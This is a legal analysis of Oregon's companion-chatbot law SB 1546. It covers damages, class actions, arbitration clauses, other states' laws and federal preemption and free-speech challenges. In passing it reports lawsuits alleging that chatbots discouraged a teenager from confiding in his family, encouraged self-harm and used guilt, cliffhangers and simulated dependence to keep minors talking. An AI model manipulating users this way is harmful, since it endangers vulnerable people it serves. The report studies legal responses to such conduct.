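Lawyers often compare SB 1546 with the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data. BIPA also lets individuals sue, with damages of up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Baker Botts says BIPA has led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements, and argues that Oregon's law follows "the same structural template".

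Two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court made BIPA so expensive. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after an amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The court held that she could sue over the violation itself, without showing any further harm.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a restaurant chain's workers had to scan their fingerprints to use its computers. The court held that each scan created a new claim. White Castle had estimated that this rule could cost it more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The judges acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature.

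Illinois legislators responded in August 2024 by amending BIPA so that a company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. On April 1, 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit also covers lawsuits already pending. Hutchinson's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* describes that ruling as a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, so the state's own courts could still disagree. Sidley reports that people still file BIPA suits frequently and that the sums remain large when a class has many members.

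The most important difference from BIPA, Illinois's biometric privacy law, is that Oregon requires an injury. Under *Rosenbach*, lawyers could find a company with a faulty consent form and sue on behalf of everyone it had scanned, without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The law firm Baker Botts quotes Oregon's injury requirement but calls it a "low bar", which understates how many potential plaintiffs it excludes.

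Counting violations is also different under SB 1546, because many breaches are things an operator failed to do, while each scan in *Cothron* was something White Castle did. On the other hand, Oregon's legislators passed their law 19 months after Illinois adopted its limit and didn't include a similar limit. A plaintiff could cite that as a sign that they accepted repeated recoveries, although they may just not have considered the question.

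Oregon's law may be harsher than BIPA in one respect, because it may give judges no power to reduce an award that seems excessive. BIPA's sums are maximums, and judges can award less or nothing. SB 1546 doesn't say "up to", and Oregon courts have treated a similar sum in the UTPA as mandatory.

### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Oregon's rules of procedure once barred class actions for statutory damages. The ban covered "statutory minimum penalties" under the UTPA, a federal lending law "or any other similar statute", so it would probably have applied to SB 1546.

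The legislature removed that bar with *House Bill 2585* (2009). Rule 32 of the *Oregon Rules of Civil Procedure (ORCP)*, which governs class actions, no longer contains it, and SB 1546 doesn't add one. Users can therefore seek the $1,000 as a class in state court.

The 2009 act did add a limit to the UTPA itself. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Stewart v. Albertson's, Inc* (2021) explains why. Paul Cosgrove, a lobbyist for financial companies, pointed out that a "willful" violation can be merely negligent, so a technical mistake could cost a business $200 for every customer. Representative Chris Garrett, who later wrote the Supreme Court's 2025 *Bellshaw* opinion, worked on a compromise. Under *ORS 646.638* (Oregon.Public.Law), a class can recover the $200 only if its members lost money or property because of a reckless or knowing violation.

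SB 1546 has no such clause. A class of companion chatbot users could seek five times as much per person for a careless breach. An operator might ask a judge to apply the UTPA's limit, but it covers only class actions brought under the UTPA's section on private suits.

Statutory damages in a class action can far exceed what customers lost. BP's Oregon gas stations charged customers an improperly disclosed 35-cent fee for using a debit card. A court awarded $409.3 million in statutory damages, according to Willamette Law Online's *Scharfstein v. BP West Coast Products, LLC* (2018). The class had more than two million members, according to Bland's *Major Victory in Oregon Vindicates Class Actions*, and each was due $200 for a loss that could have been as little as 35 cents. The award survived BP's appeals.

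#### Which users could form a class

Before a class action can go ahead, a judge must find that the members' claims raise common questions and that a class action is better than separate suits. The judge considers whether the common questions outweigh the individual ones, and whether each claim is too small to be worth bringing alone.

Paying subscribers are the most likely class. If an operator had no suicide protocol, they could all argue that it sold them a service it had no right to provide, and billing records would show what each one paid. If that theory succeeds, someone who paid $10 for a month could recover $1,000. Teenagers with emotional injuries would have a much harder time forming a class, because a judge would have to consider what each one's chatbot wrote, how it affected them and what else was happening in their lives.

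The plaintiffs must write to the company at least 30 days before they claim damages as a class. The company can then defeat that claim by making a reasonable effort to find everyone affected, offering them appropriate compensation and stopping the conduct.

Ending a class action this way may be expensive. In *Stewart*, shoppers accused Safeway of raising the regular price of meat during "buy one, get one free" promotions. Safeway offered refunds with interest, and the trial court dismissed the damages claims. The Court of Appeals reversed because the shoppers had alleged a reckless or knowing violation and the offer didn't include the $200 the legislature had set for such violations. By the same reasoning, an operator probably couldn't end a class action under SB 1546 by refunding a month's subscription.

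An operator might not get to keep damages that class members don't claim. Rule 32 directs at least half of that money to legal aid through the Oregon State Bar, and the rest to purposes connected with the case or its class members.

#### In federal court

Companies can often move a class action to federal court if more than $5 million is at stake and the parties come from different states. The federal court then applies federal rules to decide whether the case can proceed as a class action. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), the US Supreme Court let a class seek statutory penalties in federal court even though New York law prohibited such class actions in its own courts. So if Oregon restored its old bar on such class actions, operators might still face them in federal court.

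*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) helps operators more. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that every class member must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages, so only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses could recover for the false label. An operator could use this ruling to challenge a class that includes users who never minded the missing notice. Oregon's injury requirement supports a similar challenge in state court.

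### When a total becomes unconstitutional

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits extreme awards. In 1919, the US Supreme Court upheld penalties of $75 against a railroad that had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. The Court said a penalty is invalid only if it is plainly unreasonable and "wholly disproportioned to the offense".

That test concerned a single penalty, but federal appeals courts have since applied it to the total in a class action. One upheld a judge's decision to cut an award for unwanted phone calls from $1.6 billion to about $32 million. In *Bellshaw*, the Oregon Court of Appeals agreed that judges should examine the total, and told the trial court to consider whether it was proportionate to the violation and to the law's goals. It noted that Farmers hadn't meant to break the law and that nobody had shown any harm from the notices. The Supreme Court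 didn't review this guidance in its later decision.

An operator would have an obvious argument for reducing an award of $4 billion for 5,000 users. An award of $5 million would be much harder to attack, partly because everyone who collects under SB 1546 must have suffered an injury. The operator also has to raise the argument promptly. In *Scharfstein v. BP West Coast Products, LLC* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 2018), BP waited too long and the court refused to consider it.

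### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

The terms users accept when they sign up may keep many of them out of court. An arbitration clause requires them to take disputes to a private arbitrator, and a class waiver bars them from joining a class action. SB 1546 prohibits neither, and federal law limits states' power to prohibit them. Courts must generally enforce arbitration agreements, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that states cannot make class procedures a condition of enforcing them.

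An arbitrator can still award the $1,000 under these clauses, but each user has to bring a separate claim, which few people will do for that amount. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of individual claims at once, which can leave the company with a large bill for arbitration fees.

Character.AI's terms cover "all disputes or claims that have arisen or may arise" between the user and the company. When parents sued in Texas, Google and Character.AI's founders argued that the terms bound the parents too, although they hadn't signed anything, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). One of those parents later told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited the company's liability to $100. An Oregon judge might well refuse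 to enforce a cap at a tenth of the statutory sum, but an arbitrator could end up deciding that instead.

Minors have a better chance of getting out of the agreement, because the general rule of American contract law lets them cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. A minor who wants to sue should make the cancellation clear, since continuing to use the app as an adult could confirm the agreement.

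The rule doesn't guarantee a quick route to court. The Texas parents complained that they had no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause bound their children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). A judge lifted the pause on one child's court claims after the child's side reported that an arbitrator had found the clause didn't cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

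California courts have reached different results on whether suits against the gaming platform Roblox must go to arbitration. One court sent a privacy suit over children's data to arbitration, finding that the sign-up page had given users clear notice of the terms, the National Law Review reports. *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated* (Field, 2025) reports that another California judge refused to order arbitration for a boy who said a sexual predator had targeted him on the platform. The judge relied on a recent federal law against forced arbitration in sexual assault and harassment cases.

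A teenager whose companion chatbot made sexual advances could try to use the same federal law in Oregon. The operator would argue that software can't commit harassment. The boy's case doesn't resolve that question because he accused a human predator. A teenager harmed by guilt-inducing messages or missing break reminders would have to rely on the ordinary rule about minors' contracts.

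## How does Oregon's law compare with those of other states?

SB 1546 covers fewer chatbots than the companion laws of California and Washington, but it has the most demanding rule for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts. California's law has let individuals sue for $1,000 per violation since January 1, 2026, so the accounts that call Oregon's law the first of its kind to allow such suits are wrong. California is therefore the best place to look for signs of how Oregon's law will work, but few have appeared so far, and California has already rewritten its rules for minors.

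### The three West Coast laws

California's law is SB 243, which Dwight Holton of Lines for Life took to the sponsor of Oregon's bill. Washington's is HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Oregon's. The table is based on the Oregon Legislative Assembly's enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The California column describes the law as of December 2026.

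| | Oregon | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship, by three listed means | Gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs | Gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship |
| Trigger for minors' rules | Operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Operator knows | Operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
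| AI notice for all users | If a reasonable person would think it was human | Same test | Always, at the start and every three hours |
| Reminders for minors | Take a break, and this is AI, every three hours | Same, during continuing interactions | This is AI, at the start and every hour |
| Crisis protocol | Refer to 988 or a youthline, then intervene further using clinical best practices | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service; also covers eating disorders |
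| Engagement limits for minors | Rewards, guilt, simulated dependence and romance, among others | None | Eight listed techniques |
| Reporting | Yearly referral count on a public website | Yearly count to a state office, from July 2027 | Yearly count on the website and in the app |
| Enforcement | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Private suits for the same sums | Private suits for actual damages, which a court may triple; attorney general |

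California and Oregon are the states with statutory damages, and Washington has none, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). FPF's comparison is a useful guide to these laws, and the enforcement section of its article names the two states correctly, but the overview of Gluck's chart names Washington instead of Oregon. Washington doesn't require a separate report, but operators there must publish the same yearly count of referrals as in the other two states. Gluck's chart lists Washington as having no comparable reporting requirement.

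#### Which chatbots they cover

The states' definitions differ most in how they affect general-purpose chatbots. California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it can do. An assistant that remembers its users and answers them warmly can probably sustain a relationship, even if its makers didn't intend it to. Someone using ChatGPT in Vancouver, Washington, may therefore have protections that a user in Portland, Oregon, lacks.

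Both neighbors also treat talking toys more strictly than Oregon does. They exempt a voice device only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to cause an emotional response. The Oregon Senate removed a very similar condition from SB 1546.

#### When the rules for minors apply

If a user repeatedly mentions eighth-grade homework, Oregon's rules for minors would probably apply, but California's apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Washington also requires that knowledge, unless the chatbot is directed to minors.

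Gluck calls Oregon's standard the broadest of the three, which is fair for an ordinary app with a mixed audience, but similar standards are common nationally. Tobey and colleagues found that most of the twelve state companion laws they compared apply when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

#### What chatbots may not do to keep minors talking

Washington's list of manipulative techniques includes encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults, and the law requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from doing this. Similar conduct is central to the case behind Oregon's bill, in which Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. Oregon's list has nothing equivalent, so a plaintiff there would have to show that the chatbot's message broke another rule, such as the one on content that encourages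 suicide.

The Washington law also covers statements designed to discourage breaks. These could include the "before you go" cliffhangers that De Freitas and colleagues found most effective, which Oregon's rule on guilt probably doesn't cover. Washington's list also includes asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

Oregon has some protections that Washington lacks. Its limit on reward systems could apply to streaks and bonus points that have nothing to do with an emotional relationship, whereas all eight techniques in Washington's law involve starting or prolonging such a relationship. Oregon's reminder also has to suggest a break, while Washington's only has to repeat that the chatbot is artificial.

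#### What happens in a crisis

Oregon's most distinctive rule covers users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia also require some form of escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Only Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that escalation should be.

Tobey and colleagues write that the only other law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice is Hawaii's, which requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. They overlook California's SB 243, which has the same requirement.

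Oregon's wording is demanding, but plaintiffs may find it hard to enforce until clinicians agree on best practices for chatbots. Washington's "reasonable methods" standard gives operators more freedom over detection, but its law is more specific about harmful content. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against output that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. Washington's rule would clearly cover a chatbot that explained a method in a neutral tone, whereas in Oregon the operator could argue that the chatbot had not encouraged self-harm.

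### Was Oregon the first state to let users sue?

California was the first state to combine safety rules for companion chatbots with a private right of action, according to a January 2026 article in the National Law Review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 243, on October 13, 2025, more than three months before Oregon's bill had its first reading. AI Law Wiki overlooks SB 243 when it calls SB 1546 the first chatbot law to allow individual lawsuits, as does Baker Botts, which titled its advice on SB 1546 "the first chatbot law with real teeth".

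Oregon's section on lawsuits closely follows California's. Both require an injury, set damages at the greater of $1,000 per violation or the plaintiff's actual damages, and allow injunctions. Oregon's also includes the phrase "ascertainable loss of money or property", but that probably adds little, because losing money is already an injury in fact. The difference over legal fees could matter more. California's law includes reasonable attorney's fees in what a successful plaintiff can recover, while Oregon's leaves them to the judge's discretion, so a lawyer deciding whether to take a $1,000 case would prefer California's wording.

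Oregon's legislature finished work on its companion law on March 5, 2026, six days before Washington's, but Gluck notes that Washington's governor signed first, a week before Kotek.

Washington's approach to damages can favor plaintiffs with larger losses. Someone who spent $10 on a subscription because of a violation could recover $1,000 in Oregon but at most $30 in Washington, where a court may triple the loss. Someone who spent $600 on virtual gifts would recover $1,000 in Oregon for one violation and up to $1,800 in Washington.

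A plaintiff without a financial loss is much better off in Oregon than in Washington. Washington's HB 2225 relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue over injury to their "business or property". A teenager whose only harm was distress would probably have no claim under that act, but could sue in Oregon over an "other injury in fact".

However, Washington's attorney general can enforce the act before any user has sued. SB 1546 does not give Oregon's attorney general that role.

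### The twelve states with companion laws

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on September 1, 2026. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count was eleven in June, when Eichen and Leong listed Hawaii's bill as awaiting the governor's signature.

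California, which already had a law on companion chatbots, passed another on September 10, bringing the total to at least thirteen laws. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by then, so the number of states with such laws has probably changed little since.

All twelve states require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. New York and Rhode Island impose no additional duties for minors. Connecticut has the strictest rule for minors, forbidding operators to offer them a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. An operator there could break the law before its chatbot had said anything harmful. In Oregon, an operator that took reasonable measures would have a defense even if one of those interactions took place.

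California, Oregon and Washington all let private individuals sue. FPF says this departs from most chatbot bills introduced in 2026, which relied mainly on state attorneys general for enforcement. New York, which regulated AI companions before California did, also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Several of the other states amended their bills during the spring, so the versions introduced early in the year don't reliably show who can sue under the final laws.

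Public enforcement can give companies clearer instructions. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules for that state's law on August 11, more than four months before the law takes effect. Nobody in Oregon has the power to issue rules for SB 1546.

### Did the industry write the other states' bills?

Oregon's law soon became part of a dispute over who was writing chatbot legislation. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska were strikingly similar to SB 1546 but added exceptions.

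Except for Georgia's, the bills all exempted chatbots that were part of another service, an exemption that could cover companies such as Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also limited when the rules for children would apply. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account. Under either test, an operator could more easily ignore signs of a user's age than under Oregon's.

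Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on March 18. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Transformer that technology lobbyists commonly supply the full text of bills and use other groups to make the bills appear to have local support. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance worried that legislators would believe they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

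Google didn't respond to Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill. Bagchi said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with legislators on individual provisions. The group also objected to Hawaii's test for minors, but for the opposite reason from the safety advocates. It argued that the test could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users.

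Transformer does not report that Google shaped Oregon's law. It describes SB 1546 as the stricter law that the other bills resemble, and raises suspicions about the parts of those bills that differ from it. The industry was still involved in Oregon, where TechNet, whose members include Google, negotiated over the bill.

The similarity also doesn't prove that anyone copied Oregon. Nebraska's bill had reached a committee by February 18, and Georgia's Senate passed its bill on March 6, the day after Oregon's final vote. Those bills may have drawn on an early draft of Oregon's, or on a common source such as SB 243. Coordination could reasonably explain why the carve-outs are worded so similarly, and Google's involvement in three of the states makes it more plausible, but the texts alone don't establish who wrote them.

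NPR's September investigation, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, found that some other states' laws exempt popular chatbots. Oregon's law has no such exemptions, though its narrow definition may have much the same effect.

By September, Idaho and Hawaii had enacted the bills that Transformer described. Colorado, Georgia and Nebraska had also passed companion chatbot laws, though Nebraska did so through a different bill. Arizona isn't among the twelve. As written, the laws in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska cover many more chatbots than Oregon's does. But wherever a law kept an exemption for chatbots inside other services, some of the most widely used products could still be exempt.

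### California's first year

California's SB 243 is the closest existing test of Oregon's law, since it combines a suicide protocol with the same $1,000 damages. Its first eleven months offer little evidence of how such a law works in practice, partly because operators don't have to send referral counts to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027.

California's reports should still arrive before useful figures from Oregon. The first will cover 2026, when SB 243 was in force all year, while Oregon's first full year of figures may not appear until the end of 2028. California's office must also post the data on its website, so researchers won't have to search for each company's page. Like Oregon's counts, California's won't show whether anyone used the referrals.

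The best-known lawsuits against chatbot companies don't test SB 243. Adam Raine, for example, died more than eight months before it took effect. In August 2026, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit against Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots can cause or contribute to addiction, depression, self-harm and sexual exploitation among young people. Those would count as injuries under SB 243, but a plaintiff can also bring such claims under ordinary injury law, and must do so for anything that happened before 2026.

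SB 243's fixed sum is most useful to people with small losses, who would usually need a class action to make a suit worthwhile. The same is probably true in Oregon, so a first year with few lawsuits there wouldn't necessarily mean operators were complying.

Like Oregon's law, California's SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their suicide protocols but doesn't specify how much detail. Claude could well fall within California's broader definition of a companion chatbot. If California accepts protocols as general as the one Anthropic has published for Claude, companies will have little reason to write more detailed ones for Oregon.

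Chatbots now respond reliably to explicit statements about suicide, but there is no good way to tell how much of this is due to SB 243. OpenAI had reported a large improvement in October 2025, before the law took effect, and companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity throughout this period.

### What California changed in September 2026

California revised its approach before the first reports came in. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The state Senate had given it final approval by 39 votes to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the signed text. OpenAI supported it, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

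Most of California's new duties begin on July 1, 2027. From then on, companion apps there will by default limit a 15-year-old to one hour per session and two hours per day. They also won't send push notifications or use earlier conversations in new ones, and only a parent can change these settings. In Oregon, a 15-year-old will get a reminder after three hours but can ignore it.

California will also impose several requirements that Oregon does not. Operators will have to determine users' ages, mainly from signals that phone operating systems and app stores provide, or else give every user the protections meant for children. They must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and take measures to reduce them. From 2029, they will also need independent audits, though companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

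In California, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text lets them choose the crisis line instead. That option is close to the "warm handoff" that Zuromski and colleagues want researchers to test, so California may produce evidence on whether it works. An operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

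The new list of things a chatbot may not do to a child is longer than Oregon's list and avoids its worst drafting flaw. Operators must take reasonable measures against a chatbot "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", whether or not the chatbot seems human. They must also take reasonable measures against a chatbot encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about health or safety concerns.

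California enforces its law differently from Oregon. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child can sue over certain violations but can recover only actual damages. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. These limits address businesses' complaint about lawsuits over technicalities more fully than Oregon's injury requirement does.

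People can still claim $1,000 under California's SB 243 for breaches of the duties that Adam's Law left in place, including the AI notice and the suicide protocol. But Adam's Law repeals SB 243's separate duties toward minors, so from 2027 Oregon will be the only West Coast state where a minor can claim a fixed sum because an operator broke a rule specifically for minors.

The changeover also seems to leave a gap between the old duties and most of the new ones. The section that repeals the old duties has no delayed start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the new duties. During those months, California would have no companion-specific rule requiring break reminders for minors, while Oregon's would be starting.

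After July, California's rule on default settings could affect who is covered in Oregon. If an operator switches off memory for children nationwide to comply with California's rule, it could argue that its children's version no longer meets Oregon's definition, which requires memory. A plaintiff would answer that the product as a whole still uses memory to simulate a relationship. If the operator won, a child in Oregon would lose the protection of SB 1546, including the right to sue, and have only the safeguards the operator adopted for California.

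## Could federal law or the Constitution block it?

Nothing in federal law clearly blocked SB 1546 as of early December 2026. Congress could still override it, but the only chatbot rules that either chamber has passed would leave nearly all of it in place. A free-speech challenge threatens the limits on what a companion may say to minors more than it threatens the rest of the law. Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, is probably a weak defense because a chatbot writes its own replies. No lawsuit against SB 1546 is known, although a recent filing could have gone unreported.

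### The executive order on state AI laws

Federal law can override state law (preemption). An executive order can't do this by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute, or a rule that Congress has authorized an agency to make.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened some of the states' federal broadband funding, and it called for a bill that would override state AI laws except those on child safety.

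That exception limits what the White House would ask Congress to override, but it doesn't limit which laws the task force may challenge. SB 1546 is also only partly a child safety law, since its AI notice and suicide protocol cover adults too.

The White House followed the order with a legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to let states enforce general laws, including those that protect children. SB 1546 applies only to AI, so it might not qualify as a general law. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

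A federal lawsuit would need a legal basis other than the order. The government could argue that Oregon is burdening interstate commerce by regulating a product that companies offer nationwide. The closest Supreme Court ruling, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), favors Oregon. It let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The government's argument would be stronger if an Oregon court applied the law's duties toward minors to children in Ohio.

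The host of Frost's program said that the order "actively blocks state regulation", which overstates its effect. The host then asked Senator Reynolds whether she was worried about a federal suit. Reynolds said that if the government wanted to sue, "I say bring it on." She said "we are not that concerned" because more than 30 states had a similar bill.

A law doesn't become constitutional because 30 states pass it, but the number of states may matter politically. Six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

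### What Congress might do

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*. The version prepared for that vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), has a section on consumer chatbots of all kinds. That section would apply when a provider knows or should know that a user is under 17.

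The chatbot would have to disclose that it is AI at the start of the first conversation and whenever the user asks. If the user brought up suicide, the provider would have to supply crisis resources. The provider would also need reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot suggests a break after three hours of continuous use.

The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and states could still give minors greater protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), a conflict generally exists when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. An operator could easily obey both the bill and SB 1546. Oregon's protections for adults wouldn't conflict with the bill's chatbot section either, because that section has no rules for adults.

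The KIDS Act would rely on the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general for enforcement, so an operator might argue that private suits for $1,000 per violation obstruct that system. The argument looks weak because the bill expressly lets states enforce stronger protections and preserves their injury and product liability laws.

Critics still distrust the clause. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who opposed the bill, warned that the clause could invite "costly litigation against stronger state laws", according to his office. Senator Maria Cantwell said the Senate didn't want to preempt lawsuits over social media design, as Axios reported in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Representative Frank Pallone replied that the clause was meant to protect states' power to pass and enforce stronger laws, and its wording supports that reading for SB 1546.

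In the Senate, the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act on August 5, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). The bill would require parental consent before teenagers use a chatbot and make the most protective settings the default, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The version introduced in April would have overridden conflicting state laws but let states protect children under 13, The Daily Signal reported. That would have left Oregon's rules for older teenagers less secure. The committee approved a substitute text, so the clause may have changed.

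The GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. If the bill became law, Oregon's limits on how companions treat minors would matter mainly when an operator broke the federal ban.

#### A broader override

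A general ban on state AI laws would threaten SB 1546 more than any of the bills about children would. The House once passed a ten-year ban, but the Senate rejected it, as Thayer (2026) recounts in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*.

A newer draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. SB 1546 regulates finished companion chatbots, not their development, so the override probably wouldn't apply to it.

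In June, the White House made another offer to Congress. It would support federal online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Either plan could end the right to sue under SB 1546 if its override were broad and had no exception for child safety or private lawsuits.

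None of these proposals had become law as of the last report, in mid-November. In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, noted that they might not pass quickly. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that senators were looking to the annual defense bill instead. An amendment to the Senate's version would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms.

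Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin also introduced a bill on November 16 to stop companies from forcing cases into arbitration when a minor was harmed online. The bill could remove one of the main obstacles to a teenager's suit under SB 1546. But it expires if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after Oregon's law takes effect.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech or force people to speak. Whether it covers a companion chatbot's replies is unsettled. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the amendment protects developing and using chatbots, since a user who writes a prompt chooses words to communicate ideas.

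The best-known ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI argued that the output was protected, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. The judge accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but wasn't ready to hold that the output was speech. The company had compared its product with video games and other expressive media without explaining why words assembled by a language model count as expression.

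That ruling is useful to Oregon, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind courts in Oregon. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

If the output is speech, a judge must decide how strictly to review each part of the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it has to. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rules that don't restrict speech need only a rational basis, which almost any sensible rule has.

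| Part of SB 1546 | Most likely test | Risk of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | Lenient test for factual disclosures | Low |
| Referral to 988 | Lenient test or a stricter one | Fairly low |
| Reminder to take a break | Disputed | Moderate |
| Limits on romance, dependence and guilt | Strict scrutiny | High |
| Limit on reward systems | Intermediate scrutiny or rational basis | Fairly low |

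#### Notices, referrals and reminders

Courts are lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own products. The Congressional Research Service explains that such a law must reasonably relate to a sufficient government interest and can't be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The AI notice fits this test well because it is short, true and about the operator's own product.

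The 988 referral is a harder case because the operator doesn't run the crisis line. California had required clinics opposed to abortion to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court sided with the clinics. It held that the lenient test didn't apply, partly because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide. An operator could make the same objection. Oregon could answer that a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion. Even under a stricter test, the state has a powerful interest in preventing suicide and requires little more than a phone number and a link.

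The annual report is also required speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oregon, ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. Oregon's requirement is easier to defend because it asks for a count and a description of a safety procedure, not a company's views on a political controversy.

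The break reminder is more open to challenge. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta, Snap and other technology companies, has challenged warning labels on social media in several states. In its Minnesota complaint, NetChoice (2026) argues that the state can't make websites deliver its preferred message. It cites a federal judge's 2025 ruling that blocked a Colorado warning requirement that applied only to minors. Colorado's appeal was pending when NetChoice filed the complaint. The group made a similar argument when it sued New York on November 13, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026).

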